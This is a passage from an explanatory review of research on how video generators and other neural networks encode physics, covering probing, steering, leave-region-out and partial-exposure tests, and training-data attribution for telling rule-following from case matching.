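A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

A high probe score means that a weighted sum of the layer's activity tracks the speed, but later layers may not use that sum, and training may not have put it there. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained transformers to predict the next view of two moving discs. A probe slightly more flexible than a weighted sum could read the discs' positions and velocities from the trained networks, but in nearly every version of the task it did almost as well on a network with random weights. Researchers therefore compare a probe's score with its score on untrained networks, on the raw input or on shuffled labels.

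### Possible and impossible events

To test a probe, researchers need the network's activity for videos whose physics they already know. A diffusion model normally starts from noise and makes its own video. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, got round this by running the sampler backwards. In the models they studied, the network looks at a partly denoised latent Z at time t and outputs v, the rate at which Z should change. One step of generation is

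Z(t + Δt) = Z(t) + Δt × v(Z(t), t)

Undoing this step exactly would require v at the earlier latent, which is unknown. Esmati and colleagues instead used v at the later latent, which is nearly the same when the steps are small. They took 100 steps from a finished video back to noise, recording the activity of every layer along the way. Running the recovered noise forwards again reproduced the video with minor flaws.

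One study tested WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B on two benchmarks that pair possible events with impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. When the input was halfway between noise and clean video, linear probes on WAN correctly classified 81.27% of clips as possible or impossible, averaged over its layers and both benchmarks. The figure for V-JEPA 2, which encodes videos instead of generating them, was 71.36%. Probes on the compressed latents that the generators take as input scored 50%, which is chance.

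Esmati and colleagues conclude that the generator itself constructs the physical signal. But the latent must already contain the difference between the clips, because a decoder can turn it back into a video in which the object visibly vanishes. The network puts that difference into a form that a simple probe can read.

With 20 backward steps instead of 100, the reconstructed video still looked much the same, but the probes' accuracy on WAN fell from 82% to 57%. The signal was also much weaker on IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras, where all the models scored between about 55% and 68%.

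Whether generators encode more physics than other video networks depends on the probe. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) used pairs of nearly identical videos, one plausible and one not, and counted a pair as correct only if the probe judged both videos correctly. With linear probes, the generator LTX-Video scored 50.2%, slightly ahead of every non-generating network. With probes that could compare frames, it scored 83.0% and came last, while the original V-JEPA reached 95.0%. Shuffling the frames lowered LTX-Video's scores by at least 25 percentage points with every probe, so its scores depended on the order of events. For V-JEPA 2.1 on IntPhys 2, two of the three probes did just as well on shuffled frames, which suggests they were using some cue other than motion.

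### Speed, direction and gravity

A network could detect a vanishing object without representing how fast anything moves, so Esmati and colleagues also probed their three generators on Kang and colleagues' parabola videos. The probes predicted the ball's starting position with an R² of at least 0.99 in all three. For its starting velocity, R² was 0.88 in WAN and between 0.99 and 1.00 in the other two. If the velocities were spread evenly from 1 to 4, typical errors would be about 0.3 for WAN and less than 0.1 for the others.

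These models were large generators trained on ordinary video, and they received the whole clip of the ball's motion. Kang and colleagues' models, which had changed the speeds of unfamiliar balls, were trained only on simulated balls and received three frames. So the result makes it plausible that those models also encode speed, but doesn't establish it.

In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) measured more quantities in larger generators, using 200 simulated videos for each type of motion. They added noise to each video, ran a single denoising pass and read only the activity around the ball, which was 1% to 2% of the total. The table gives R² for the network's activity, with R² for its input in brackets.

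| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a rolling ball | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
| Total momentum in a collision | 0.74 (0.50) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.58 (0.59) |
| Strength of gravity | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |

The gravity row is the most informative. Gravity shows only in how speed changes over time, so the network had to combine information from across the clip. Speed itself is fairly easy to read from the input, partly because the compressor merges several frames into one.

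Probes could read a rolling ball's speed and direction from the internal activations of Wan and CogVideoX even when the input was almost pure noise and probes on the input itself did no better than chance. The one clean frame the networks received shows only where the ball starts, so the correct direction must have come from faint traces of the motion in the noise.

The network's activity for frames before a collision also carried information about the balls' speeds after it. This information may have come from the later frames rather than from prediction, because the network had already received a noisy version of them and processes all the frames together.

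Kneifl and colleagues then tried their probes on new scenes, such as ones with a can instead of the ball or a checkerboard floor instead of wood. After they rescaled each probe's output using ten videos of the new scene, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora. Wan and CogVideoX therefore encode motion in a way that depends little on what the moving object looks like. The new scenes kept the same physics and the same ranges of speed, so this test doesn't show whether the encoding extends to unfamiliar speeds. Kneifl and colleagues point out that their probes read physical states and don't test whether the law connecting those states holds inside the network.

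### Readable layers and important layers

The layer where a quantity is easiest to read may contribute little to producing the motion. Esmati and colleagues found that plausibility was easiest to read in layer 22 of 30 in WAN, layer 21 of 30 in CogVideoX and layer 17 of 28 in LTX. They then generated videos while adding noise to one layer at a time. Plausibility fell most when they disrupted layers 3 to 5 in WAN and the first few layers in CogVideoX. In LTX, disrupting early or late layers reduced plausibility more than disrupting the middle ones.

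Esmati and colleagues suggest that early layers establish the physical structure and later ones make it easy to read. They may be right, but noise in an early layer passes through every later one and could damage much more than the physics. They also measured the damage with their own plausibility probes, which might score a badly drawn video as an impossible event. The mismatch is a good reason not to assume that the most readable layer controls the motion, but it is weaker evidence about where the network computes the motion.

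*Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch among attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of the video and from the text prompt to the video. The study examined WAN-1.3B, mainly as it generated a bouncing basketball. Disabling one small group of heads ruined the ball's path, but other heads traced the path just as visibly and contributed little to it.

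Their study also offers an explanation for broken laws based on how the network encodes position, rather than on missing quantities or similar training clips. This encoding weakens attention between distant regions. Early in denoising, the ball has several candidate positions in each frame, and its path settles within about 5 of the 50 steps. Once its position is fixed in one frame, nearby positions in the neighbouring frames become more likely, even if the ball should have moved further, so it may float or freeze in mid-air. Li and colleagues weakened this effect of distance and report that the videos became more physically plausible. The explanation fits balls that stop, but not the slow balls that sped up in Kang and colleagues' experiments, because favouring nearby positions should slow a ball down.

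### Is there a shared physics engine?

A physics simulator stores an object's velocity once and uses it for every calculation. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of shared store in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, neither of which generates videos. In V-JEPA 2, probes could barely separate possible from impossible clips until about a third of the way through the network, where their accuracy jumped from around 50% to between 85% and 95%. Probes could read direction of motion starting at about the same depth, and speed from the earliest layers.

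If the network judged plausibility from the same numbers that encode direction, probes for the two should rely on similar patterns of activity. Joseph and colleagues measured the angle between the patterns, where 0 degrees means identical and 90 means unrelated. In the middle of the network, the average angle was 69 to 75 degrees between direction and plausibility, and 80 to 83 between speed and plausibility. Direction took up as many as 136 of a layer's 1,024 dimensions, so a random pattern would overlap with it by about 13%. The measured overlap was 7% to 13%, no more than chance.

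Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence against a physics engine with compact, reusable variables. It counts against the simplest version, which uses the same few numbers for every purpose. But a simulator that checked for impossible events would also store the result separately from the velocities it used. The network could therefore still calculate plausibility from motion, even if it encodes the two in unrelated patterns.

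When Joseph and colleagues stopped the layers around the jump from attending to nearby moments, the model's accuracy at judging plausibility fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, close to chance. The object's direction was still readable, with R² falling only from 0.97 to 0.83. So a network can still hold an object's direction in readable form after losing the ability to judge whether the event was possible.

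### Changing the activity

To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers can change the activity that encodes it and see what happens to the output. This is called steering. The output has to be something other than the probe's own reading, which was the difficulty with Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*. Alam took a plausibility probe from one layer of VideoMAE and added its weights, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by a strength α, to that layer's activity. The same probe then switched its verdict. But its score after the change is

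w·(h + αw/‖w‖) + b = (w·h + b) + α‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A large enough α must switch the verdict, whatever the network does with the information. Changes to later layers had no effect, and Alam reads this as showing where the physics is located. They could not have had any effect, because the probe reads an earlier layer.

Kneifl and colleagues tested their steering on 52 starting noises from which each generator produced a ball rolling left. They pushed the generator's internal activity towards "right" during the first quarter of denoising. In the resulting videos, the ball rolled right in 45% of cases for Wan, 35% for CogVideoX and 31% for Open-Sora. Asking for a ball rolling right in the text prompt worked in 30%, 1.7% and 4% of cases, respectively. Pushing towards "left" never made a ball roll right, but it often disrupted the motion. In Open-Sora, only a third of the balls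 still clearly rolled left.

This is good evidence that the generators use the direction they encode. However, Kneifl and colleagues couldn't steer any other quantity, and direction is a poor test of case matching. The training videos surely contain plenty of objects moving both ways, so a network that selects similar clips by direction would also reverse the ball's direction.

Brodjian and colleagues could read the positions of objects from a network's activity but had little success using that reading to control its predictions. In their simulated world, an observer sees two discs through a fan of 128 rays, and each frame is a single row of pixels. A linear probe read the discs' positions and velocities with an R² of 0.87. The researchers then changed the network's activity so that the probe would read a new position for one disc. Even with the best settings, the error in the predicted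 frame fell by only 4%. A separate network, trained to produce suitable activity directly from the discs' positions and velocities, reduced the error by 66%. So the predictor could draw the disc in its new place, but the probe hadn't identified the activity that controlled where the disc was drawn.

They suggest that the predictor shifts its recent frames and then refines the result, without using positions as such. A network only has to keep information that affects its predictions, and when discs move steadily, a shifted frame may be enough to predict the next one. To make this shortcut less useful, they trained a version with eight rays in which the viewpoint changed from frame to frame. The probe's edits then worked better, scoring 0.55 instead of 0.21 on a scale where −1 matches the old scene and 1 matches the new one.

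### A case matcher needs the speed too

A network that copies similar cases has to compare the new input with them, and to match on speed it needs some measure of speed. With the Gaussian kernel from the toy task, any new speed x can be worked out from its similarities to two of the training speeds:

x = 2.5 + ln(similarity to speed 3) − ln(similarity to speed 2)

At speed 5, the two logarithms are −2 and −4.5, which gives 2.5 − 2 + 4.5 = 5. A linear probe on the logarithms of the similarities would therefore recover every speed exactly, including speeds far outside the training range. At speed 5, the matcher would still predict 5.8 metres instead of 10.

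We would therefore expect to be able to read speed from inside a model whether it follows rules or matches cases. Having the speed is evidently not enough for a model to generalise, since Kang and colleagues' collision models did no better at unfamiliar speeds when given the speeds as numbers.

Most of the probing experiments also used finished clips that the model had not generated. In a physically correct clip of uniform motion, the ball's speed in the opening frames equals its speed later on, so it's unclear which of the two a probe is decoding. The two speeds differ when a model makes a mistake, such as when a ball starts at speed 2 and the model continues its motion at 1.25.

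A more decisive experiment would use a model like Kang and colleagues', trained only on speeds from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4. The experimenter would first find a way to write a speed into the model's activity, and check that writing 1.1 or 3.9 produces a ball moving at that speed. Without this check, a failed edit might only mean that the probe had found the wrong activity, as with the discs. The experimenter would then write in 2. If the ball moved at 2, the model would have a usable relation between speed and motion, and its mistakes would come from misreading the opening frames. If the ball still moved at 1.25, the later layers would be replacing an unfamiliar speed with a familiar one, which is case matching. Speeds above 4 would be a stricter test, because a model could produce a speed of 2 by blending slow and fast clips.

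Finding the calculation itself would be even stronger evidence. In the diffusion model that added letters, Kim and colleagues found the products of sines and cosines that the rule for modular addition requires. None of these studies of video models has identified a comparable calculation that turns speed into the next position.

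## How to test a network for case-based generalisation

A network's internal activity rarely shows whether it follows a rule or matches cases. More direct tests change the training data and measure how the outputs change, or compare the outputs with those of a simple program that copies similar cases. Most of these tests require knowing the training data and training the network several times.

### Removing a region and retraining

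In a leave-region-out test, the experimenter removes every training example from one region of the input range and trains a network on the rest. A control network trains on data missing the same number of examples, picked at random from the whole range. The experimenter then tests both networks on questions from the removed region that neither has seen. If only the control succeeds, the first network failed because it lacked similar examples, since both trained on the same amount of data.

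Hu and colleagues gave their control much less training data than the network with the missing square, and the control still succeeded. They also tested GPT-2 at different stages of training. After one or two passes through the data, it got most sums wrong both inside and outside the square. A clear difference in accuracy between the two areas appeared only after about the fourth pass, so an experimenter has to check that the network has learned its training data before testing it on the missing square.

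Testing a network on progressively wider gaps in the training data can show how it fills them. In the toy task, distance is twice the speed. A learner that copies the nearest case is wrong by 1 metre in the middle of a gap 1 metre per second wide, and by 2 metres when the gap is twice as wide. A learner that draws a straight line across the gap makes no error at either width. If the outcome were the square of the speed, the straight line would be wrong by 0.25 in the middle of the narrower gap and by 1 in the wider one. Doubling the gap therefore doubles the error from copying in the toy task, and quadruples the error from drawing a straight line when the outcome is the square of the speed. The error of a network that has learned the relation does not increase in this way.

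The total number of training examples should stay the same as the gap widens, as it did in the missing-speed experiments. A very wide gap can also remove facts that the rule requires, such as a column sum with a carry.

### An invented example with a bouncing ball

Suppose a ball always rebounds to 80% of the height it fell from. An experimenter has 3,000 simulated clips with drop heights spread evenly from 1 to 4 metres. They remove the drops between 2 and 3 metres and train a video model on the remaining 2,000 clips. They then give the model the opening frames of drops from the removed heights and measure how high the ball rebounds in each generated video. These numbers are made up.

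The training clips must end at the top of the first rebound, because longer clips would show balls falling from every height in the gap. A ball dropped from between 3 and 4 metres rebounds first to between 2.4 and 3.2 metres, and then to between 1.92 and 2.56 metres.

The table gives the rebound heights that three strategies would produce, in metres.

| Drop height | Rule | Nearest case | Training mean |
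|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1.76 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 2.4 | 1.92 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 2.6 | 2.08 | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| 2.8 | 2.24 | 2.40 | 2.00 |

Subtracting the correct rebound from each prediction gives the pattern of errors that would favour each strategy.

| Drop height | Errors favouring the rule | Errors favouring the nearest case | Errors favouring the training mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | −0.16 | +0.24 |
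| 2.4 | 0 | −0.32 | +0.08 |
| 2.6 | 0 | +0.32 | −0.08 |
| 2.8 | 0 | +0.16 | −0.24 |
| Average size | 0 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

A network that copies the nearest case predicts too little rebound for the lower balls and too much for the higher ones, with the largest errors near the middle of the gap. A network that reverts to the mean makes the opposite errors, and they are largest near the edges. The average size of the error doesn't show this pattern, and it would make a model that ignores the drop height look better than one that uses it.

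The experimenter should also look at individual videos, because a diffusion model can produce different videos from the same opening frames. If half the balls dropped from 2.4 metres rebound to 1.6 metres and half to 2.4, the average rebound is 2.0 metres, which could be mistaken for reversion to the mean even though no ball rebounded to that height.

Suppose the errors are −0.13, −0.27, +0.28 and +0.12, which is close to the nearest-case pattern. The first retraining check is the random control, which involves training a new model on the original 3,000 clips minus 1,000 chosen at random. If the new model's errors in the same range are below 0.02, the missing region caused the failure.

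As a further check, the experimenter moves one edge of the gap by also removing the drops between 3.0 and 3.4 metres, and adds clips at the remaining heights to keep the total at 2,000. The nearest cases are now at 2.0 and 3.4 metres, so their midpoint moves from 2.5 to 2.7 metres.

| Strategy | Drop of 2.6, before | Drop of 2.6, after | Drop of 2.8, before | Drop of 2.8, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
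| Rule | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Nearest case | 2.40 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 2.72 |
| Training mean | 2.00 | 1.86 | 2.00 | 1.86 |

If the model copies the nearest case, a ball dropped from 2.6 metres should now rebound much lower and one from 2.8 metres should rebound higher. That result would be hard to explain otherwise, since the law and the test clips have not changed.

### Setting two features against each other

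A feature-conflict test doesn't require a gap in a numerical range. One example is giving a blue ball to a model trained on red balls and blue squares. The result shows which feature has more influence on the output, but not whether the network follows a rule or matches cases. A network that turns the blue ball into a square could be matching cases, or it could be applying the rule "blue objects are squares", which holds for every training clip.

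Dasgupta and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two questions. Objects have two features: the discriminant, which determines the label, and the distractor, which is irrelevant. In their illustration, green objects are daxes and purple objects are feps, whatever their shape. Three copies of the learner each train under a different condition and must then label a green circle.

The table compares a rule learner, which uses as few features as the examples allow, with an exemplar learner that uses Medin and Schaffer's similarity formula. Each feature on which two objects differ multiplies their similarity by 0.3. In the third condition, the green diamond appears twice as often as each purple object, which makes the two labels equally common.

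| Condition | Training examples | How often a rule learner answers "dax" | How often an exemplar learner answers "dax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Depends on the rule it picks | 50% |
| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Always | 77% |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep), purple diamond (fep) | Always | 61% |

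In the cue-conflict condition, a colour rule and a shape rule fit the examples equally well. Among many learners with no preference for either feature, half of the rule learners and half of the exemplar learners would answer "dax". If nearly all learners choose by colour, they have a preference for colour, which either kind of learner could have.

Partial exposure adds a purple diamond, labelled "fep", to the training set. Diamonds now have both labels, so a rule based on shape no longer works, and a rule learner has to use colour. The purple diamond has much less effect on an exemplar learner because it shares neither colour nor shape with the test object, the green circle. The purple circle still resembles the test object as closely as the green diamond does, which makes the exemplar learner more likely to answer "fep".

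The zero-shot condition has no circles in training. It checks that the learner can use colour at all and can cope with an unfamiliar shape. The experiment then gives two measures, where accuracy means the share of correct answers on the held-out combination:

feature-level bias = accuracy under cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar bias = accuracy under zero shot − accuracy under partial exposure

A rule learner has an exemplar bias of zero, because seeing purple circles doesn't change its rule. The exemplar learner in the table has a bias of 0.77 − 0.61 = 0.16.

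Dasgupta and colleagues ran the experiment on film reviews, where the label was positive or negative and the distractor was whether the review contained the word "film". A small recurrent network, which reads words in order, was 84% accurate under zero shot, 30.1% under partial exposure and 19.7% under cue conflict. It had an exemplar bias of 0.54 and a strong bias towards the irrelevant word.

One study tested image networks on photographs of faces, using six pairs of features such as hair colour and sex. The exemplar bias was larger when the distractor was easier to learn, but it was still above zero for pairs where the networks preferred neither feature. The bias did not depend on the size of the network.

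Partial exposure also creates a correlation between the distractor and the label, and a network might just be sensitive to that correlation. Dasgupta and colleagues tried to rule this out with other training sets that had the same correlation, and the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. But this control is weaker than it looks, because with two equally common labels and no green circles in training, only the partial-exposure mix produces a correlation that strong. Their control for the face pictures therefore had to include the combination under test, at a rate equivalent to a quarter of the green objects being circles, which would by itself improve accuracy on green circles.

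### Planting misleading examples

One of the face experiments also shows how correct training examples can mislead a network. The task was to recognise men, and the training set contained no blond men. Networks that had seen no blond people were 75% accurate on blond men. When training included correctly labelled blond women, accuracy fell to 60%. The blond women didn't contradict any rule for recognising men, but they gave the network a misleading match for blond men.

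This kind of test compares a network trained with the planted examples to one trained with the same number of ordinary examples in their place. The planted examples must obey the same law as the rest. If they included clips in which a ball dropped from 2 metres rebounds to 1 metre instead of 1.6, even a network that had learned the rule would have to fit them, so a change in its predictions would not be evidence of case matching.

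Mirrored videos meet this requirement. Kang and colleagues trained a model on them and found that some slow balls in its generated videos reversed direction. A stricter test would vary the share of mirrored clips in the training data. If reversals became more common as the share rose, case matching would be a better explanation than a general loss of accuracy.

Planting examples in the training data can reveal case matching only if the experimenter guesses which feature the network compares. If the planted examples don't change the network's output, the network may have learned the rule, or the examples may not have been similar enough by the measure the network uses.

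### The partial-exposure test on transformers

A transformer can learn from its training data, which changes its weights, or from examples in its prompt, which leave the weights unchanged. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, ran the partial-exposure test on small transformers with the examples supplied each way. Each object was a list of 64 numbers, 32 for each of its two features, so that neither feature was easier to detect.

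To test learning from weights, the researchers gave each type of object the same label throughout training. The transformers then labelled the held-out combination by the rule every time. To test learning from the prompt, the researchers first trained transformers on sequences whose labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the transformers had to read the labels from the 12 examples in the prompt. These transformers were equally likely to choose the label of either similar example, as an exemplar learner would be.

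Chan and colleagues tested language models trained on ordinary text. They put the examples in the prompt, describing objects by colour and shape and labelling them with nonsense words. A model with 70 billion weights preferred colour under cue conflict, so they measured how much more often it used the relevant feature under partial exposure than under cue conflict. By this measure, it was partly rule-based. Models with 7 billion and 1 billion weights were less so, and the smallest behaved almost exactly like an exemplar learner.

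Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many simple rules and that larger language models learn to look for them. In support of this, small transformers learned to apply rules to prompts when their training required it. Making them larger without changing the data did not lead them to apply rules, although they were still far smaller than the language models.

Chan and colleagues' partial-exposure task and the addition test with GPT-2 require different abilities, so their results can differ even though both networks learned by changing their weights. In the partial-exposure task, the network only has to ignore an irrelevant feature and choose a label it already knows. In the addition test, no feature is irrelevant, and the network has to compute each answer in the missing block of sums. Passing a partial-exposure test is therefore weak evidence that a network can extend a numerical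 rule.

Later work showed that learning through weight updates is not always more rule-like than learning from a prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and Chan (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave large pretrained models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt, though there were exceptions. The fine-tuned model improved when its training data also included conclusions that a model had drawn from prompts.

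### Comparison with an explicit predictor

Another approach is to write a program that copies the answer from the nearest training case, then compare its answers with the network's. This needs the training data and a measure of distance, but no retraining. The experimenter should choose the distance measure before seeing the network's answers, because adjusting it afterwards can make the program fit almost anything. Comparing the network with other simple predictors, such as a straight-line fit, shows whether the nearest case explains its answers better than they do.

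*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) compares robot movements generated by diffusion models with those in the training data. In familiar situations, the generated path almost perfectly overlapped the closest training path, and the second closest was a much worse match. This alone doesn't prove copying, since a correct path in a familiar situation should resemble a correct path from training. The models also produced paths close to the training ones in unfamiliar situations, which is stronger evidence of copying.

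*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) compared the language model GPT-J with a rule program and an exemplar program. The researchers chose GPT-J because its training text is public. The task was to turn adjectives into nouns, as in "available" to "availability" or "selfish" to "selfishness". They fitted both programs to words in GPT-J's training text, then tested all three systems on invented adjectives that the text did not contain.

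Both programs agreed with GPT-J equally often on adjectives ending in -able or -ish. Each of these two groups nearly always takes a single noun ending, so such regular cases can't separate the two explanations. The programs differed on less regular adjectives. For the invented word "pepulative", the rule program chose "pepulativity". Influenced by common words such as "manipulativeness", the version of the exemplar program that counted how often each word appeared chose "pepulativeness", which GPT-J also preferred.

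Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J does not use rules for this task, but the comparison with invented words is less decisive. For adjectives ending in -ous, the best exemplar program agreed with GPT-J 70% of the time and the best rule program 66%. For those ending in -ive, the figures were 69% and 66%. Chance agreement would be about 50%, so neither program describes GPT-J well on these words, and a better rule program might close the gap. But GPT-J was also sensitive to the frequency of individual words, even regular ones, which a rule wouldn't explain.

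Comparing a network with explicit predictors throughout training can also reveal changes that testing only the final model would miss. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), small transformers predicted the next state in random sequences generated with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. The memorising predictors identified which training source had produced a sequence and used that source's probabilities. The generalising predictors used only frequencies in the sequence itself. With an intermediate number of training sources, the transformer's predictions first approached those of a generalising predictor and later moved towards those of a memorising one.

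### Tracing an output to its training examples

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. The usual target is the leave-one-out effect, which is how much the output would change if the network had trained without that example. Measuring this directly takes at least one training run per example. *LoRIF* (2026) measured it for 50 examples in the smallest GPT-2, using 50 random starts to average out random variation, and needed 2,550 runs.

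Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining. Let f be the output of interest and L(z) the error on training example z. Removing z changes f by approximately

∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

As in the tangent kernel, each gradient lists how a quantity changes when each weight changes slightly. The Hessian, H, describes how the total training error curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, estimates how far the weights would move after the removal.

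The network with one weight gives a simple check of the formula. Suppose the distances for speeds 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 4 and 6.7. The best weight is 2.15, which predicts 10.75 at speed 5. With half the squared error as L, the third example has a gradient of 3 × (6.45 − 6.7) = −0.75. The curvature is 1² + 2² + 3² = 14, and ∇f is 5. The formula predicts a change of 5 × (−0.75) / 14 = −0.27. Retraining without the third example lowers the prediction to 10, a change of −0.75. The estimate is too small because the formula keeps the curvature at 14, but removing the third example takes away 9 of those 14 units. With thousands of examples, each usually supplies a far smaller share.

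If the distances are 2, 4 and 6, every example fits the line exactly, so every ∇L and every influence is zero. This is correct, since any two of the examples still give a slope of 2. But losing one copy of an example also wouldn't affect a case matcher that has two copies of each. Low influence for each example can mean either a rule or many similar cases, and removing the similar examples together distinguishes the two better.

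For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Even with an approximation, ranking all the training documents for a single question takes about as much compute as training the model did, according to Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They instead sampled 5 million documents and ranked them for two language models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, on factual questions and simple mathematical ones.

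For the smaller model, at least one of the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions, compared with 30% for the larger model. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, although some of the answers did occur elsewhere in the sample. Documents that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line also tended to influence the answers to other slope questions, and many of the most influential ones gave the formula or code for the calculation.

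Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on general procedures when they reason. The results are evidence against the models looking up whole answers, but they don't rule out matching smaller pieces, since many influential documents showed similar calculations with other numbers. Ruis and colleagues also acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents that the sample missed, though they think this unlikely. To check the method, they removed influential examples from fine-tuning data and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

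Attribution scores are often unreliable. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found them fairly accurate for small, shallow image networks but often wrong for deep ones. The influence-function formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which rarely happens in large networks. *f-INE* (2025) found that three common methods gave inconsistent scores across training runs that differed only in the order of the training data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that leave-one-out retraining is also an imperfect standard, because its results vary by chance.

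In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the examples a model learned from. They trained pairs of small language models, one with and one without the sentences showing a particular pattern, and kept test questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right. In their largest model, up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences showed the pattern for phrases such as "there are few cars". The figure was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for words such as "himself", for which a simple keyword search reached 100%. Many of the other influential sentences were indirectly relevant, so the low scores don't mean the rankings were random. Each model was trained only once, which limits the conclusions. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any single type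 of attribution method may give an incomplete picture.

Attribution for video has to separate an object's motion from its appearance. In *Motion Attribution for Video Generation*, Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026) weight the error at each point in the picture by how much that point moves. They then compare the gradients of two clips, leaving out H to reduce computation. Processing 10,000 clips took about 150 hours on one graphics processor, after which each new query took less than a minute. They had to correct for clip length because longer clips otherwise ranked higher regardless of content.

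Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring 10% of clips gave livelier motion than fine-tuning on all of them. Seventeen people preferred the fine-tuned model's motion to the original model's in 74.1% of comparisons. But livelier or more convincing motion doesn't show that the model has learned a law. The rankings for different kinds of motion also overlapped. In two datasets, 44% and 46% of the most influential clips for bouncing were also among the most influential for floating. The model may learn both from the same clips, or the scores may be too coarse to separate them.

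Wu and colleagues used these scores to choose clips for fine-tuning, not to explain a video the model had already made. They suggest using a model's own faulty videos as queries. If a ball wrongly turns around because the model is matching cases, mirrored clips should rank highly. Removing those clips and retraining the model would show whether they caused the reversal.

### Errors of inference

If a model's pretraining data is unknown, it may include examples from the gap. Hu and colleagues could not rule this out for the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which showed no obvious hole in base-9 addition. Training from scratch avoids this problem and also tests whether pretraining caused a failure. GPT-2 still had a hole in base-9 addition when Hu and colleagues trained it from scratch, although it answered more than 98% of randomly held-out sums correctly.

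A failure is also weak evidence of case matching if the training data do not determine the rule. An experimenter can check for this before running a test by trying to write down two simple rules that fit the training data but give different answers on the test. For example, if every ball in the training clips is rubber, the clips don't show how high a steel ball will bounce. Partial exposure avoids this problem by including an example that rules out the simple alternative.

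The experimenter's idea of similarity may differ from the network's. Hu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained Llama may have relied on sums outside the removed square. Removing the wrong examples can make a network that matches cases look as if it has learned a rule. A network may also succeed without obvious overlap between training and test inputs. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) reports that convolutional networks generalised to test data sharing no features with the training data. Using several measures of similarity is safer than relying on one, as long as the experimenter chooses them in advance.

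As in the collision task, tests inside the convex hull can't distinguish a rule from careful blending when the relation is a straight line. Testing a curved relation well outside the hull distinguishes them better. In the bouncing-ball example, if gravity is 10 metres per second squared, a ball takes √(h/5) seconds to fall from height h. For a drop of 8 metres, extending the straight line between drops of 3 and 4 metres gives 1.37 seconds, while the rule gives 1.26. At 30 frames per second, the difference is about three frames, which is large enough to measure. Inside the hull, at 2.5 metres, the line between drops of 2 and 3 metres differs from the rule by only about a tenth of a frame.

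Finally, thousands of test clips from one trained network are evidence about only one training run. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) stresses that training on the same data can produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary. If training settled on colour in half of all runs and on shape in the other half, five runs would all agree about 6% of the time, and eight runs less than 1%. Detecting rare successes takes even more runs. Gray's transformers recovered a hidden answer in only 8 of 80 short runs, so a test of five runs would more likely than not have found no successes.
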